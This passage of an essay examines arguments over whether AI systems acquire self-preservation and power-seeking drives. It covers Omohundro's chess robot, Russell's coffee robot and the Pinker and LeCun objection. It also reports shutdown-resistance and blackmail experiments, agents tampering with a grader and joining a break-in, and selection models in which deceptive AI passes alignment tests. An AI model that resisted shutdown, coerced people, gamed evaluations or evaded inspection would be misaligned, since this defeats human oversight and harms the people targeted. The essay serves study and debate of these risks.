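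Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, derives the resistance to being turned off from expected utility. The robot compares its possible futures, and those in which someone has unplugged it contain no chess.

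He also needs to explain why an AI would become this rational. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 each time to fly to a city she prefers. After three flights she is back where she started and $300 poorer. Agents with such preferences lose resources for nothing, so a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove these preferences.

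Omohundro's talk brings in natural selection here. He says that rival species exploit each other's irrational behaviour, as business rivals do, and that selection then tends to remove it. This gives some support to the premise that agents become more rational. But he adds that selection removes only the weaknesses competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses. Without the remark about selection, his argument could still rest on the AI's own reasons for improving itself. The remark also concerns competition between species in general, so a critic of massive modularity or the cheater detector could accept it.

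The argument has a weakness unrelated to evolution. Bostrom points out that someone who never meets a clever bookmaker may lose very little by having inconsistent beliefs. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that even a robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent, because we can describe it as maximising a utility function that values twitching. To predict that an AI will resist being turned off, we also have to assume that it cares about future states of the world and pursues them over time.

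Alex Turner and colleagues proved more precise results in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and then choose among three other outcomes. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, shutting down will be best a quarter of the time, so staying on is better for three-quarters of goals. But developers don't pick goals at random, and Turner has since warned against treating these results as evidence about trained networks.

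### Would a machine want to take over?

Steven Pinker, who popularised the Santa Barbara programme's attack on social science in *The Blank Slate*, uses evolution to argue that fears of AI are misplaced. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he says that people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, human tyrants are products of natural selection acting on one species of primate. He finds it telling that few of the pessimists imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anybody.

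In their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so the systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them. They also suggested that if we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might not think that intelligence and dominance go together.

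Early writers on AI risk had used much the same argument. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines someone punching an AI. A person who was punched would clench his fists before he had time to think, because retaliation protected his ancestors. The AI has no such reflex and might just decide to stand somewhere else. Yudkowsky thinks that selection also made human goals centre on the self, and that an AI has no selfishness to remove unless somebody adds it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismiss the idea of robots resenting their "low tribal status" as science fiction. They think the danger is that an AI may have other uses for the energy and materials people need.

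The 2001 text also shows how an AI without emotions could still be dangerous. An AI that controls traffic might want more memory to model congestion better. If it valued only fast journeys, it might run over pedestrians without any hostility, because it had never considered that this was bad.

John Tooby sided with Pinker. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concludes that a mind becomes more capable by combining many specialised programs, and that there is no master algorithm to discover. The argument repeats his case for modules, and the success of general training methods since then has made it less persuasive.

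Tooby's reassurance about motives was more careful. He wrote that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI systems, which at the time had at most trivial motives, no comprehensive picture of the world to connect them to, and few possible actions. He added that it would be insane to turn them into creatures "seething with desire, and able to act". Developers have since given AI agents much broader knowledge, many more ways to act, and long tasks to complete. Two of his three grounds for reassurance are therefore much weaker, though it is debatable whether such agents are "motivated" in his sense.

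The dependence test gives different results for the modest and ambitious versions of the objection. The modest version is that an AI won't crave status or revenge merely because it is intelligent. This repeats the warning against anthropomorphism and doesn't need Pinker's evolutionary account of male ambition. Pinker calls goals "extraneous" to intelligence, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis.

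The ambitious version of the argument is that an AI won't try to survive or gain power at all. This doesn't follow even if everything Tooby and Cosmides said about human motives is true. Birds can fly because of natural selection, but aeroplanes fly without it. To rule out self-preservation in machines, Pinker and LeCun would have to show that only natural selection can produce it.

### Fetching the coffee

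Replying to Zador and LeCun in a 2019 online exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them. Its best plan is therefore to disable the person if it can, even though it has no survival instinct and doesn't want power.

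LeCun answered that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without safeguards. One such safeguard would be a penalty for harming people. In Russell's example, any penalty above 0.01 would be enough, but if the chance of being switched off rose to 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.2. Pinker also expects ordinary engineering sense to be enough, as it is for food processors and table saws.

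This answer concedes Russell's point, because engineers need a safeguard only if the goal creates the problem. The remaining dispute is whether they will notice missing safeguards before the machine can do serious damage. In 2017 Russell and colleagues showed mathematically that a robot unsure of what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. So the tendency to resist being switched off isn't inevitable, which is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive.

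In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a better objection. He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things: the bundles of drives in evolved creatures, which stay the same across situations and are tied to a sense of self, and the narrow targets of AI systems, which apply only in a particular context. The summary of Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* accordingly describes instrumental convergence as a false analogy with living organisms.

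That is unfair to Omohundro. He does compare such machines with living things, and says the chess robot would behave like a human sociopath, but his argument starts from the robot's goal and doesn't rely on the comparison. Boudry is right, though, that much depends on the kind of goal. Russell's robot has a narrow goal and still has a reason to stay on, but only for a few minutes. An AI with a project lasting years would have more reason to protect itself and more time to find ways to do it. The contrast with evolved creatures illustrates Boudry's distinction, but we can find out which kind of goals current systems have only by observing them.

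### Tests of shutdown

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had cited as a sign that AI systems want to survive "like we do". The researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy and that nothing else mattered. They also gave it an email that said the company no longer wanted to advance renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server.

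When the magazine asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. This is Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume a survival instinct. But the researchers had supplied the goal, made it overridingly important and provided the escape route, so the test is weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use.

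Other tests gave models less encouragement. In 2025 the research organisation Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in some cases despite instructions to allow it. In that year's blackmail experiments, some models threatened an executive when the only thing at stake was their own replacement.

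There are at least four possible explanations. A model may reason that it can't finish its work if it is shut down. It may imitate computers in science fiction that fear being shut down. Its training may have rewarded it for getting around any obstacle to completing a task, so that it treats a shutdown script much like a missing file. Or it may have misunderstood which of its instructions took priority.

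Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found evidence that unclear instructions caused the resistance. When they told the models in Palisade's test that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered occasionally despite clear instructions. It also found more resistance when the prompt said that the model would never run again. A model whose only goal was to finish a few problems would have no reason to resist more in that case, so the result is easier to explain by imitation.

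Researchers could also help separate imitation from instrumental reasoning by telling a model facing shutdown that another copy would finish the job just as well. A purely instrumental reasoner should then accept the shutdown, while a model imitating a frightened computer might still resist.

The argument that machines lack evolved drives also leaves out imitation. A language model did not evolve, but it learns from text by people who did, and who wrote a great deal about not wanting to die. It could learn to imitate their fear of death whether that fear is a specific adaptation or learned by each person. LeCun's claim that intelligence and survival are separate in AI is therefore less certain for a system that learned from human writing than for one that learned only chess.

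Instrumental behaviour needn't involve survival. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an OpenAI capability evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Controlling the grader would help with almost any task it scored, which is the kind of convergence Omohundro and Bostrom described.

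### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a separate argument that applies evolutionary theory to AI systems and doesn't depend on any claim about how human minds evolved. He argues that selection can act on these systems because they differ from one another, new versions inherit features from old ones, and companies copy some versions more than others. If competition outweighs safety measures, he expects the most influential systems to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of people.

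He imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, and others telling them not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy the instruction. Even a small advantage can be enough to make unscrupulous agents common. If each generation makes 10% more copies of them than of scrupulous agents, the unscrupulous share will grow from 1% to half in about 48 generations, which is four years if a generation lasts a month and seven weeks if it lasts a day.

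Pinker and LeCun were reassured because AI had never been through natural selection, so they should worry if Hendrycks is right and it starts to go through something similar. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication. People choose which systems to keep, and can choose docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

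Domestication works only as well as people can judge what they are selecting. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tests this with simulated models that each hold a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value to the world and a score on an alignment test. A "deceptive" belief scores well but does harm. If the correlation between value and score is ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

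1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. Models with higher scores then left more copies. With an uninformative test, deceptive beliefs rose to about 35% of the total, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. No deceptive beliefs survived with a perfect test. Eicher got the best results by improving the evaluators and updating the tests as the models changed. Real models aren't collections of independent beliefs, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

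Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, an AI that helps people has fewer resources left to copy itself. But systems that share hardware and software can all fail together, and people may then restore the ones that were helpful.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this can be enough. In a normal year, helpful copies double and selfish ones triple. In one year out of ten there is a general failure, after which people restore every helpful copy and no selfish ones. If f is the share of a family of AI systems that is helpful, the family multiplies by 3 − f in a normal year and by f in a bad one. Its long-run growth depends on

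0.9 × ln(3 − f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

This is highest when f is 0.3. A wholly selfish family grows fastest until the first failure, when it dies out, so selection favours a family in which 30% of the copies are helpful.

The result depends on people choosing well. The best value of f would fall to zero if they mistakenly restored more than a quarter of the selfish copies, or if more than a quarter of the selfish copies could restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find both kinds of threshold in their full model. They also find that people may stop making the effort to choose, because everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they worked to encourage it.

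Even when selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may be too little of it for people to survive. Stricter control may not solve this, because if inspectors make mistakes, heavy penalties can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade inspection. If control does make AI systems helpful, Lo and Zhao expect the effect to wear off after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding the systems that help them.
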